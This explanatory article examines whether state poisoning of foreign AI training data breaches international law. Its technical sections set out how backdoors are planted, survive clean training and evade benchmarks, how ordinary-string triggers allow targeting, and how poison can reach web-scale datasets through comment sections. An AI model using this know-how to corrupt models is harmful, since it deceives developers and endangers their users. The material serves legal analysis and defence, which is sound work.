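# Is deliberately poisoning a foreign state's AI training data an unlawful intervention or use of force?

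## What is training-data poisoning, and which legal rules could it break?

Training-data poisoning, or data poisoning, means deliberately altering or planting data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, so that the system learns something its developer did not intend. A poisoned image classifier might label an enemy vehicle as friendly, and a poisoned chatbot might repeat a rumour as fact. Criminals, business rivals, disgruntled employees and governments can all poison data. A government that does this to a system in another country may be breaking international law, but lawyers have only recently begun to work out which rules it might break.

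An army that relies on AI gives its opponents a motive to corrupt the data behind it. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco report in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the US military uses an AI platform, the Maven Smart System, for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI to support military decisions. Aaron Conti, a US Army major, argued in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' data. His post appeared on Articles of War, a blog of the US Military Academy at West Point. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, had already concluded on the same blog, in *Attacking Big Data* (2024), that carefully designed operations against the data behind China's AI programme need not break international law, though they added that they were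 not advocating any. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore is less comfortable with the current law, and writes in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026), also on Articles of War, that the tactic has no solid historical precedent in international law.

### How a model learns, and how bad data changes it

To build a classifier that sorts photographs of vehicles, a developer starts with a large collection of photographs that people have labelled, for example as trucks, tanks or ambulances. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. A training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the label and computes a penalty for the error, called the loss. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process with more photographs.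 After enough rounds, the outputs match the labels most of the time. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, similarly describes supervised learning as using an algorithm and labelled data to adjust a model so that it minimises a loss function. Nobody gives the model a description of a tank. It learns only from the examples, so anyone who controls them has some control over the model.

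Language models, which power chatbots, learn by the same sort of adjustment. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in text that the developer has usually collected from the web. The developer then refines the model on much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats each of these stages as a possible entry point for corrupted data, but concedes that such attacks on language models in use remain largely theoretical.

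It is not obvious why a small corrupted portion should matter, since the good examples vastly outnumber the bad. A little arithmetic helps. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, training tries to minimise

total loss = (1 − ε) × (average loss on clean examples) + ε × (average loss on poisoned examples).

With ε at one in a thousand, the clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones wherever the two groups conflict, but often they don't conflict. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of tanks with a yellow square on the turret, all labelled "ambulance", and no clean photograph contains such a square. The clean photographs train the model to label tanks as tanks, but answering "ambulance" when the square is present does not increase the loss on any of them. The parameters with the lowest total loss therefore fit both groups. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows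 only when a particular trigger appears. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026) reports a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that as few as 250 documents can be enough to create a backdoor in a large language model.

NIST points out that a backdoor works only if someone also controls the model's inputs later, to include the trigger. Other kinds of poisoning don't need this second step. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Availability poisoning aims to make the model perform worse overall.

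Developers test a model before they release it, usually on data they have set aside. These tests have a fair chance of catching general damage but are much less likely to catch a narrow change, because clean test data may contain nothing that triggers it. Hershkovitz warns that a poisoned model can pass every routine check and go into service with the manipulation intact.

### Breaking in, or publishing and waiting

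An attacker can reach the data by intrusion, which means either gaining unauthorised access to the computers that store it or getting help from an insider, such as an employee of the developer or one of the many contract workers who label examples. Someone who relabels photographs on a company's server has poisoned by intrusion, whether he hacked the server or had access as a member of staff.

In poisoning by publication, the attacker puts material on the open web and waits for developers to collect it, without breaking into any system. Editing Wikipedia also counts, since the site invites anyone to edit. The nearest real example is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites. According to Hershkovitz, the network has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, from which it may enter training data. The content may also reach users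 through retrieval, where a chatbot looks up web pages when it answers. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and so is not training-data poisoning, although a reader of the answer could hardly tell the difference. Publishing such material costs little, but it is hard to target because developers in every country can collect it, and any of them may filter it out.

Lawyers need to distinguish poisoning from two similar attacks, model poisoning and evasion. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters or code rather than its training data; White calls tampering with the algorithm a "logic attack". An agent inside a developer's network might be able to poison either the data or the model, so the two attacks can look alike to an investigator. Evasion is less similar to poisoning, because the attacker leaves both data and model unchanged and deceives the finished system with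 a misleading input. In NIST's examples, a vision system mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs and misidentifies people because of their glasses. White compares evasion to camouflage, and Jonathan Kwik's article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* groups such tricks with smokescreens against laser-guided munitions and thermal camouflage against infrared cameras.

The definition of data poisoning is not quite settled. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, includes bad data introduced during deployment, whereas NIST limits the term to the training stage. The narrower definition suits a legal inquiry better because it separates poisoning from tactics such as camouflage, which deceive a system during battle, when the laws of war already apply. Poisoning happens months or years earlier and, as White observed in Articles of War, mostly in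 peacetime.

### Three rules, from the least grave to the gravest

Corn and Jensen found no rule of international law that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. Lawyers therefore have to test a poisoning operation against older, general rules. These come from treaties, above all the UN Charter of 1945, and from customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it.

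The least grave of the three possible breaches is a violation of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. States and scholars dispute "sovereignty as a rule", the view that a cyber operation is unlawful simply because it infringes sovereignty. A graver breach is prohibited intervention, which is coercive interference in matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or defence policy. Lawyers call these matters the reserved domain, or *domaine réservé*, and the prohibition rests on customary international law. The gravest breach is the use of force, which both custom and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbid. Only an armed attack, a narrower category within the use of force, entitles the victim to armed self-defence under Article 51. To decide whether an operation without conventional weapons is a use of force or an armed attack, lawyers consider its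 scale and effects, meaning whether its extent and consequences match those of conventional force.

The classic judgment on all three is the International Court of Justice's 1986 decision in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (*Nicaragua v. United States*). In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained, armed and equipped the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow Nicaragua's government. In late 1983 or early 1984 the US President authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports. People paid by the agency laid mines in or near El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino, and the United States gave shipping no public warning. The explosions injured people, damaged property and raised marine insurance rates. US agents also helped to plan and direct attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base. US aircraft flew reconnaissance missions over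 the country and, for several days in November 1984, flew low enough to cause sonic booms. The United States also cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a total trade embargo. It defended its conduct as collective self-defence on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours, chiefly El Salvador, and refused to take part in the merits stage of the case.

The judges rejected that defence by twelve votes to three and found breaches of all three rules by the same margin. The judgment is useful because they assessed each kind of conduct separately. Laying the mines broke all three rules. The overflights violated sovereignty. Giving the contras money was an unlawful intervention but not, taken alone, a use of force. The aid cuts and the embargo did not breach the customary ban on intervention, though the embargo did breach a friendship treaty between the two countries. The judgment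 also has wider reach because a US reservation prevented the International Court of Justice from applying the Charter as a treaty. The court therefore had to set out what custom required, and custom binds states in general.

The best-known attempt to apply the older rules of international law to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which nineteen experts in international law wrote at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. Governments' legal advisers use it a great deal, but it isn't binding. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page says the book represents its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. Jensen, one of the experts, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) that they meant to record existing law, not make new law. They all had to agree on every rule, and a commentary notes where they disagreed over the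 details. More than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, commented on drafts, but the experts were free to ignore the comments.

That procedure makes the Manual a careful piece of scholarship, and it deserves about that much weight, since unanimity among nineteen lawyers doesn't establish agreement among states. For example, every expert accepted the wording of Rule 4, under which a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Yet Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, publicly questioned whether sovereignty is a rule of that kind, and Jensen himself put forward a third view in his article.

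A national position, which is a government's published statement of how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations, is a better guide to custom where one exists. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, discusses such statements about the laws of war in Articles of War's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). He considers their exact legal significance unsettled but treats them as at least evidence of what states accept as law. The CCDCOE has meanwhile begun revising its own text, as Tallinn Manual 3.0, and asked experts to suggest changes based on what states have done since the previous edition.

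### Four hypothetical cases

Lawyers in this field often reason from invented facts. CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid*, for example, tests an imaginary blackout against the rules on force, intervention and sovereignty. The four hypothetical cases below do the same for poisoning, and each involves two states at peace with each other.

**Case A, the classifier.** Agents of one state break into a server belonging to a defence contractor in another state. The server holds 2 million labelled images for training a military image classifier. The agents relabel 2,000 of them, and the classifier then misclassifies one type of vehicle as friendly. The relabelled images are only 0.1% of the set, but they may be most of the images of that vehicle. Nobody has yet used the classifier in combat.

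**Case B, the hospitals.** A state's agents alter records in the data from which a public hospital network trains a model that recommends drug doses. The network doesn't notice, and eight months later 40 patients receive wrong doses because of the model's recommendations. Hershkovitz describes a 2018 study that makes this plausible. In it, small changes to the data were enough to misdirect a dosing model for warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

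**Case C, the articles.** A state publishes 3 million articles on its own websites, without hacking or bribing anyone. Foreign developers collect the articles for pretraining, and their chatbots later repeat false claims from them to voters in another country shortly before an election. The Pravda network is a similar real-world example, but in Case C the claims demonstrably reach the chatbots through training.

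In **Case D**, an insider working for a foreign state degrades the training data for a language model that the target state is paying for. The finished model performs too poorly to use. Repairing the damage costs $200 million and takes a year of work, but nobody is hurt.

White contrasts such cases with ordinary sabotage in Articles of War, and the contrast shows why they are awkward. Someone who contaminates an armoured vehicle's fuel damages a recognisable object, and the engine fails soon afterwards. Corrupted data cause harm only after a developer trains a model on them, tests it and puts it into service, and somebody relies on its output. This takes eight months in Case B. In Case A it might take years, or the contractor might retrain the classifier on fresh images before any soldier relies on it, in which case the break-in would never lead to harm.

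This is a problem for any rule that depends on consequences. The act may have no measurable effect at first, and by the time harm occurs, many other people's decisions have come between the two. Buchan, who writes about states using AI rather than poisoning it, notes that lawyers have paid little attention to causation in the law on force because the link between act and injury is usually plain with conventional weapons. The link is not plain with a dosing model, because the hospital chose to deploy it and a doctor or nurse may have been able to overrule it.

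The three rules protect states, but the damage may fall on companies, which own much of the data and many of the models. White stresses that civilian and military users share and reuse datasets, so poison intended for one system can end up in another. In Case A, the server belongs to a private contractor. In Case C, commercial developers are the first to take in the false articles, and some of them may have their offices in neither of the two countries.

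## What has poisoned data been shown to do to AI models?

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that poisoning 0.01% of either of two large image datasets would have cost about $60. These datasets list the web addresses of images, which each developer downloads later. By then some of the addresses have lapsed, and whoever buys them decides what the developer receives. The buyer doesn't break into any system, so this counts as poisoning by publication. But it is easier to target than an article on the open web, because the buyer knows which dataset will change.

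Carlini's team showed that an attacker could cheaply get a small amount of poisoned data into a training set. Later experiments have answered much of the separate question of how that amount would affect a language model.

### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the joint study that produced the figure of 250 documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into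 each dataset, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already means visibly broken text, and the poisoned models showed increases above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

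As in the yellow square example, more clean data does not make the model less likely to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples than smaller ones.

Producing gibberish on cue is a crude behaviour, which the team chose partly because they could measure it without further training. But they saw the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later refinement on example answers. The fine-tuning result is relevant to insiders because developers often get such examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate them.

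When they continued training the German-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate they could not predict. A model trained on poisoned data may therefore no longer have the backdoor by the time it is deployed.

### A backdoor that survived clean training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished agent, a model that types commands into a computer on the user's behalf. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that lets an outsider run programs on the user's machine. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic or its fellows programme, assumed that the attacker could do nothing except add text to the pretraining data.

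They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly half a million documents. They then trained each model on clean data in three further stages: example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and practice on automatically marked computer tasks. To test each agent, they gave it about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, with 32 tries at each, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent ran the command at least once.

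They compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will later read it, such as a web page. An ordinary string turns up in the target's own files without the attacker's help. The attacker's success after all the clean training was as follows.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
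| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger (at most 0.06% of tries), and unpoisoned models never ran it.

The ordinary string matters more for the law. NIST observes that a backdoor needs someone to supply the trigger later, but this does not protect the victim when the trigger is an ordinary string, because the victim supplies it. Hu and colleagues also picked a string that would occur naturally on one particular organisation's computers. A state could therefore, in principle, publish poisoned data to the whole world and still do harm mainly in one place, which weakens the argument that poisoning by publication is too indiscriminate to be aimed at anyone.

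The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries, so an agent that ran it only 8% of the time on every prompt would score about as high. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. That is reasonable for assessing the risk of a break-in, but less useful to a lawyer who has to say how likely harm was on a given day.

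The number of poisoned documents also matters. In single training runs with the rare string, success fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% with only 2,500 poisoned documents. So although 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish, a harmful action that reliably survives later training seems to need far more. A model with 4 billion parameters is also small by commercial standards. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this.

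### Normal test scores and the proof of damage

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the later training stages, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on a lenient measure of skill with computer commands (67.2% against 64.6%) and slightly worse on a strict one (11.5% against 11.9%).

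Lawyers usually prove damage by comparing a thing's condition before and after the act. In *Nicaragua* the judges could point to injured people, damaged property and higher insurance rates. A backdoored model performs as well as it did before on routine tests, so the accused state will argue that nothing is broken.

In Case A, the poisoning may barely change overall accuracy. Suppose the relabelled vehicle makes up 0.1% of the test images, as the relabelled images do in training. A classifier that gets every one of them wrong loses 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' general benchmarks, the poisoned models outscored the clean ones by twice that much.

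The contractor would have to prove damage in some other way. It could produce the altered labels, if it knew about the break-in. It could train a second classifier on clean data and compare the two on that one vehicle, if it knew which vehicle to look at. It could also claim the cost of retraining, although the other side would say that this was the price of caution. Or it could wait for the classifier to fail in use. (Whether a model that passes its tests has lost "functionality" in the legal sense is a matter for the law on sovereignty.)

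In Case D, by contrast, the model is plainly bad, so the victim can easily show the damage but must prove that poison caused it, since projects also fail through poor engineering. None of these experiments ruined a model's general performance. Poison meant to do that would conflict with the clean data, so it would probably have to be a much larger share of the dataset. This is one reason Case D involves an insider.

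### Getting from a web page into a model

Hu's team put their poison straight into the training corpus. A state that publishes its material has to get it past the developers' crawlers and filters first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on, and simulated the rest of the journey. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived when software reduced the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance of getting all the way through is the product:

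0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would therefore have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate is based on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The team posted nothing on real websites, so they may also have underestimated how many sites block automated comments.

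They then tested whether such comments change what a model prefers. The poison favoured one company over a rival, and made up 0.1% of the tokens in the strongest version. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary clean fine-tuning, the difference from an unpoisoned model shrank to under three percentage points. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest.

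Size therefore helped the defender here, whereas it helped the attacker in the agent experiment. The results do not contradict each other, because the two teams planted different things and measured them differently, but they do not justify assuming that poison persists in general. The comment experiment is the closer match to Case C, which involves false claims rather than triggered commands. Its results are less alarming than the agent experiment's, but its models were tiny. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs, which is more worrying for Case C.

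### Government media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence on real models trained on real government text. It consists of six linked studies, five of them about China.

The first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public multilingual dataset derived from Common Crawl. The team compared the dataset with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents in the dataset, or 1.64%, shared long passages with one of these collections. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%.

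Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers in the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized phrases distinctive of state media. They gave the models the first half of each phrase, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. This suggests that the models' training data included the original texts.

In the third study, the team further trained Llama 2, an openly available model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese text. After only 6,400 government-scripted articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did Chinese web text in general. These comparisons distinguish the effect of the scripts from any general tendency of Chinese-language writing to favor China.

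The fourth and fifth studies again used commercial models, this time with the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On topics unrelated to China, their judgements split about evenly. Questions from real users produced the same pattern. The sixth study compared 37 countries whose languages few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

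On a companion website, the team reports repeating some of this work with newer models. *Model Audit* covers nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all still answered more favourably about China in Chinese. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 also showed the press-freedom pattern, across 38 countries. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer models completed more of the state-media phrases than older ones, but the comparison is a little uneven because the team gave the newer models an extra instruction to continue the text without comment.

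Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study settles the matter, and that nobody can go back and train the same commercial model without the state media. Together, the six studies provide good evidence that government text changes models' output, but they offer no evidence that any government intended this. Waight and colleagues themselves consider the influence so far "indirect and unintentional".

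The longer trend also gives little evidence of an intentional propaganda campaign. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, the collection that Hu's team used, and its multilingual counterpart. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and sorted outlets into government-controlled and independent. In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Controlled outlets more than doubled their pages around 2016, but the sharp rise in their share after 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets blocked the crawlers, which removed their pages from the count.

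State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share can be far higher in smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%). A government trying to influence model outputs in such a language would have much less competing text to overcome.

### The Pravda network

Chinese newspapers are published for people to read, and chatbots learn from them as a side effect. The Pravda network is the case where observers most often allege that someone planted material for models to learn from.

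The Pravda network is a collection of websites that copy pro-Russian material, translate it by machine and post it in bulk. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* dates its activity to 2014 and reports that it has targeted more than eighty countries and regions. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites. The researchers sampled ten of them for 48 hours each and estimated that the whole network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. They thought this estimate was too low, because a site outside the sample, aimed at the United States, had published more in two days than all ten combined. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, later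 counted 6.3 million articles for 2025.

The American Sunlight Project also argued that the network was built for machines. The sites had no search function, bad formatting and unreliable scrolling, so their operators seemed to care little about human visitors. The group called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. The inference is sensible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the group itself discussed two other explanations that would also account for the volume of articles. The operators might want to saturate the web, or they might hope that people will believe a claim more readily when they see it on several sites. Poor website design is weak evidence of what a state intended, and the number of articles doesn't show who gave the orders.

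DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl had archived the articles extensively. Developers collect data from Common Crawl, but they filter it, so this does not show that the articles have reached any model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, reports that the developers of that multilingual model removed the network's domains and knew of nobody who had filtered propaganda in this way before.

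DFRLab also examined Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, for memorised text, and its *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports "further signs of LLM ingestion". The lab acknowledges that this method cannot reconstruct a model's training data exactly. It also acknowledges that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, so the training data cannot include the millions of articles that the network published in 2024 and 2025.

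### How often do chatbots repeat the claims?

The network became famous in March 2025, when NewsGuard published the results of testing ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false narratives. The chatbots repeated the narratives 33% of the time, according to Shumlianskyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). NewsGuard's explanation was that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than to sway people directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

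Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a month later. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeated the tests, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or some doubt. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its figure some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

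They also propose that the citations resulted from a shortage of good sources rather than manipulation. The citations appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that reputable media had not covered. On such topics, which they call data voids, a chatbot that searches the web finds little except the Pravda article.

That explains the pattern well, but the two explanations are less opposed than the title suggests. A state that wants to influence chatbots would do best to publish on topics nobody else has written about, and Alyukov and colleagues concede that someone may create a data void on purpose. Their 13 prompts are also a small sample for estimating a general rate.

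Audits from 2026 have not established a single rate either. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but it covers controversial news of all kinds, not just Russian claims. In late April, NewsGuard tested only Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users (15%).

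Two audits in August reached different conclusions. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and Chinese ones 53%, mostly because the Chinese ones often declined to answer. These refusals counted as failures even though declining to answer is hardly the same as repeating a falsehood. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard researchers to put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR's headline called the chatbots' performance surprisingly good, but NPR was warier of the AI summaries above search results.

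For the law on poisoning, how often a chatbot repeats a falsehood matters less than how the falsehood got into the answer. When Claude repeated a pro-Kremlin claim in NewsGuard's test, it cited a Russian state-affiliated or Pravda page that it had just retrieved from the web. Alyukov's theory of data voids is also about web search. A court therefore can't tell from either the 5% or the 33% rate how much of the problem, if any, comes from corrupted training. To prove Case C, the injured state would need to show that the chatbot produces the claims with web search switched off, and then trace them to the planted articles. No audit described here has done that for the Pravda network.

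### Finding the poison and removing it

Methods for detecting poisoned data lag well behind methods for poisoning it. Hershkovitz reports that tools for screening data work poorly when the poisoned examples look valid, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions. Hu and colleagues compared poison in the form of mock conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format, with poison in ordinary prose. The prose was harder to filter and far more effective. Because so few poisoned documents are needed, a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

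If an intruder changes 2,000 labels in a contractor's dataset, a contractor that has kept a protected copy can find them quickly by comparing the two versions, once someone thinks to check. Developers who collect text from the web have no clean original for comparison. As a partial substitute, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments with suspicion.

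Hu and colleagues prefer to monitor what the agent does, because clean data is hard to guarantee. A developer can limit the agent's permissions or require a person to approve risky commands. These measures are sensible for agents but do little to protect the patients in Case B, because a wrong drug dose looks much like a correct one.

Repairing a poisoned model is even harder. Engineers can try pruning (cutting out the parts of the model that seem responsible) or unlearning (training it to forget particular data), but Hershkovitz considers both immature and costly. More training on clean data has had inconsistent results. It weakened the language-switching backdoor, nearly erased the preference between companies, and left the agent's backdoor in place. A developer who has to be certain the poisoning is gone may have to retrain the model from scratch, which for a large model can cost as much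 as the original project. Even then, the developer needs to know which data to leave out.

None of Hershkovitz's four prominent cases involves a state breaking in to poison training data. In 2016 members of the public taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave by talking to it. The 2023 attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image dataset were research demonstrations, as was the warfarin study. Only the Pravda network is linked to a state, and it publishes openly. This record is consistent with White's remark about the lack of precedent. But the absence of a public case is weak evidence that no state has tried. A model trained on a competently poisoned military dataset would still pass its tests, and a defence contractor that discovered the altered labels would have strong reasons to keep quiet about them.

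## Can poisoning training data be a use of force?

No government appears to have accused another of using force by poisoning its data, so lawyers have to reason from the general ban. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from "the threat or use of force" against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter does not define force. Buchan takes it to mean armed force, because other articles of the Charter use the words "armed force" and the negotiating record supports the same reading. In Buchan's view, armed force requires a weapon.

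A state can use force through software. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) surveyed government statements on the *jus ad bellum*, the law on resorting to force, and found no government that denies it applies to cyber operations. Every state that has discussed when a cyber operation counts as force looks at its consequences, not its means. In principle, then, publishing poisoned data for a state's AI to train on can be a use of force if it does the same harm as a break-in to poison the data that would count as one.

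### From border raids to cyber operations

The scale-and-effects test comes from paragraph 195 of the *Nicaragua* judgment, which defines an armed attack, not force in general. The judges held that a state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would have made it an armed attack had regular troops carried it out. Otherwise, the operation may be a mere frontier incident.

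The *Tallinn Manual* extends this test from armed attacks to all uses of force. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Its reasoning is that every armed attack is also a use of force, so the same method should suit both. This doesn't quite follow, because a method for measuring an operation's gravity doesn't show how grave the operation must be to count as force. But Schmitt and Pakkam found that no state had objected to the approach and that a growing number, along with NATO, had adopted it.

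States agree that an operation is a use of force in the clearest cases, when it causes substantial injury or extensive damage. Poland's example is lasting, significant damage to a power plant, and Israel's is hacking a railway to make trains collide. The examples in the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) include opening a dam to cause a flood and interfering with air traffic control so that aircraft crash.

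Scholars disagree about whether causing slight harm can be a use of force. Some think any force at all violates Article 2(4). Buchan thinks the harm must be serious enough to justify invoking so grave a rule, but admits that state practice varies. If a poisoned dosing model gave one patient a nosebleed, only the first group would call that a use of force.

### Scoring the hospitals and the ruined model

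For less obvious cases, the experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh. The idea goes back to a late-1990s article by Michael Schmitt, an American law professor. He later directed the group that expanded it in the first edition of the Manual, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013). Denmark has since named eight of the factors. The table applies them to the poisoned hospital data in Case B and the ruined language model in Case D.

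| Factor | What it measures | Case B, the hospitals | Case D, the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm to people and property | High if the wrong doses injure or kill | Limited: $200 million and a year's work, no injuries |
| Immediacy | How soon the harm follows | Low: eight months | Low: the damage shows only after training |
| Directness | How closely act and harm are connected | Disputed: a model and perhaps a doctor come between | Fairly high, if poison caused the failure |
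| Invasiveness | How deeply the operation intrudes | High: agents altered patient data | High: an insider worked against the project |
| Measurability | How precisely the victim can identify and count the harm | High once doctors trace the 40 patients | High for the repair bill, lower for lost opportunities |
| Military character | Connection with armed forces | None | None, unless the model has a military purpose |
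| State involvement | How closely the state took part | High: its own agents did it | High: the insider worked for it |
| Presumptive legality | Whether international law generally permits acts of this kind | Low: no accepted practice resembles it | Disputed: economic pressure is generally lawful, but this is sabotage |

The operations in the two columns were both slow, invasive and carried out for a state, and neither had an evident military character. They differ mainly in severity, which according to Schmitt and Pakkam is the only factor that can decide a case alone. The other factors have no fixed weights, so a government can't decide a case by adding up scores. A deeply invasive operation that merely inconveniences people would probably not count as force, but one that cripples a national economy might.

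Whether Case B is a use of force depends largely on how badly the patients were harmed, which the case doesn't specify. Too much warfarin can cause internal bleeding and too little can allow a clot, but some patients tolerate a wrong dose without lasting harm. If all 40 recover unharmed, a claim of force is weak. But if ten of them bleed seriously and three die, the harm is of a kind that every state accepts as force, provided the victim state can connect it to the agents.

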